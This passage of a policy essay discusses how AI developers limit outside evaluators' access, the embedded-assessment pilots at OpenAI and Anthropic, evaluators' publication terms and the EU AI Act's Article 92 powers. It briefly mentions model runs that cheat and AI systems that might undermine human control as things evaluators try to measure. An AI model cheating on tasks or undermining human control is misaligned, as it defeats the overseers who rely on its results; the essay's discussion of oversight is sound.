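Developers have reasons beyond self-interest to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic gave METR a related reason for its redactions, saying that the material could accelerate other AI developers. If fast progress is a danger, publishing the methods behind it could add to that danger. METR finds it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for confidential technical details.

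Anthropic proposes showing evaluators the evidence and having them publish reasoned conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this is enough. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accounting has settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

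Developers have a stronger case for keeping training methods secret than for withholding evaluation results, because a training method can help a competitor directly. A benchmark score, a standard error or the share of runs with cheating is much less useful for building a model, though it can still reveal how fast a company is advancing. Developers publish such figures at every launch, when the figures help sell the product.

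### Promises, conditions and law

METR had internal access to OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies agreed to it. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access, and METR will publish the results. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

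A company can give outside researchers less access than it voluntarily promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that they would get "employee level" access. The pilot programme that followed in November gives assessors some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but argues that it does not meet the pledge.

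OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. These projects concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They may reveal a lot about how unreleased models behave, but none is meant to measure how capable those models are.

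Evaluators have begun to set conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by a team of six. It treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of that work publicly as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

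Such terms improve on the arrangement for METR's June test, in which only an informal understanding protected METR's conclusions, but they do not oblige a developer to give any evaluator access. An evaluator who finds the terms unacceptable can decline, but the public then learns nothing, and the developer can look for a less demanding evaluator.

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent, either when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the law or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is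 higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026.

Only the Commission can use this power, so a university or non-profit would need the Commission to appoint it. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That exemption probably covers GPT-6.1 Astra, and it may cover the internal models behind OpenAI's mathematical proofs as long as the company does not release them.
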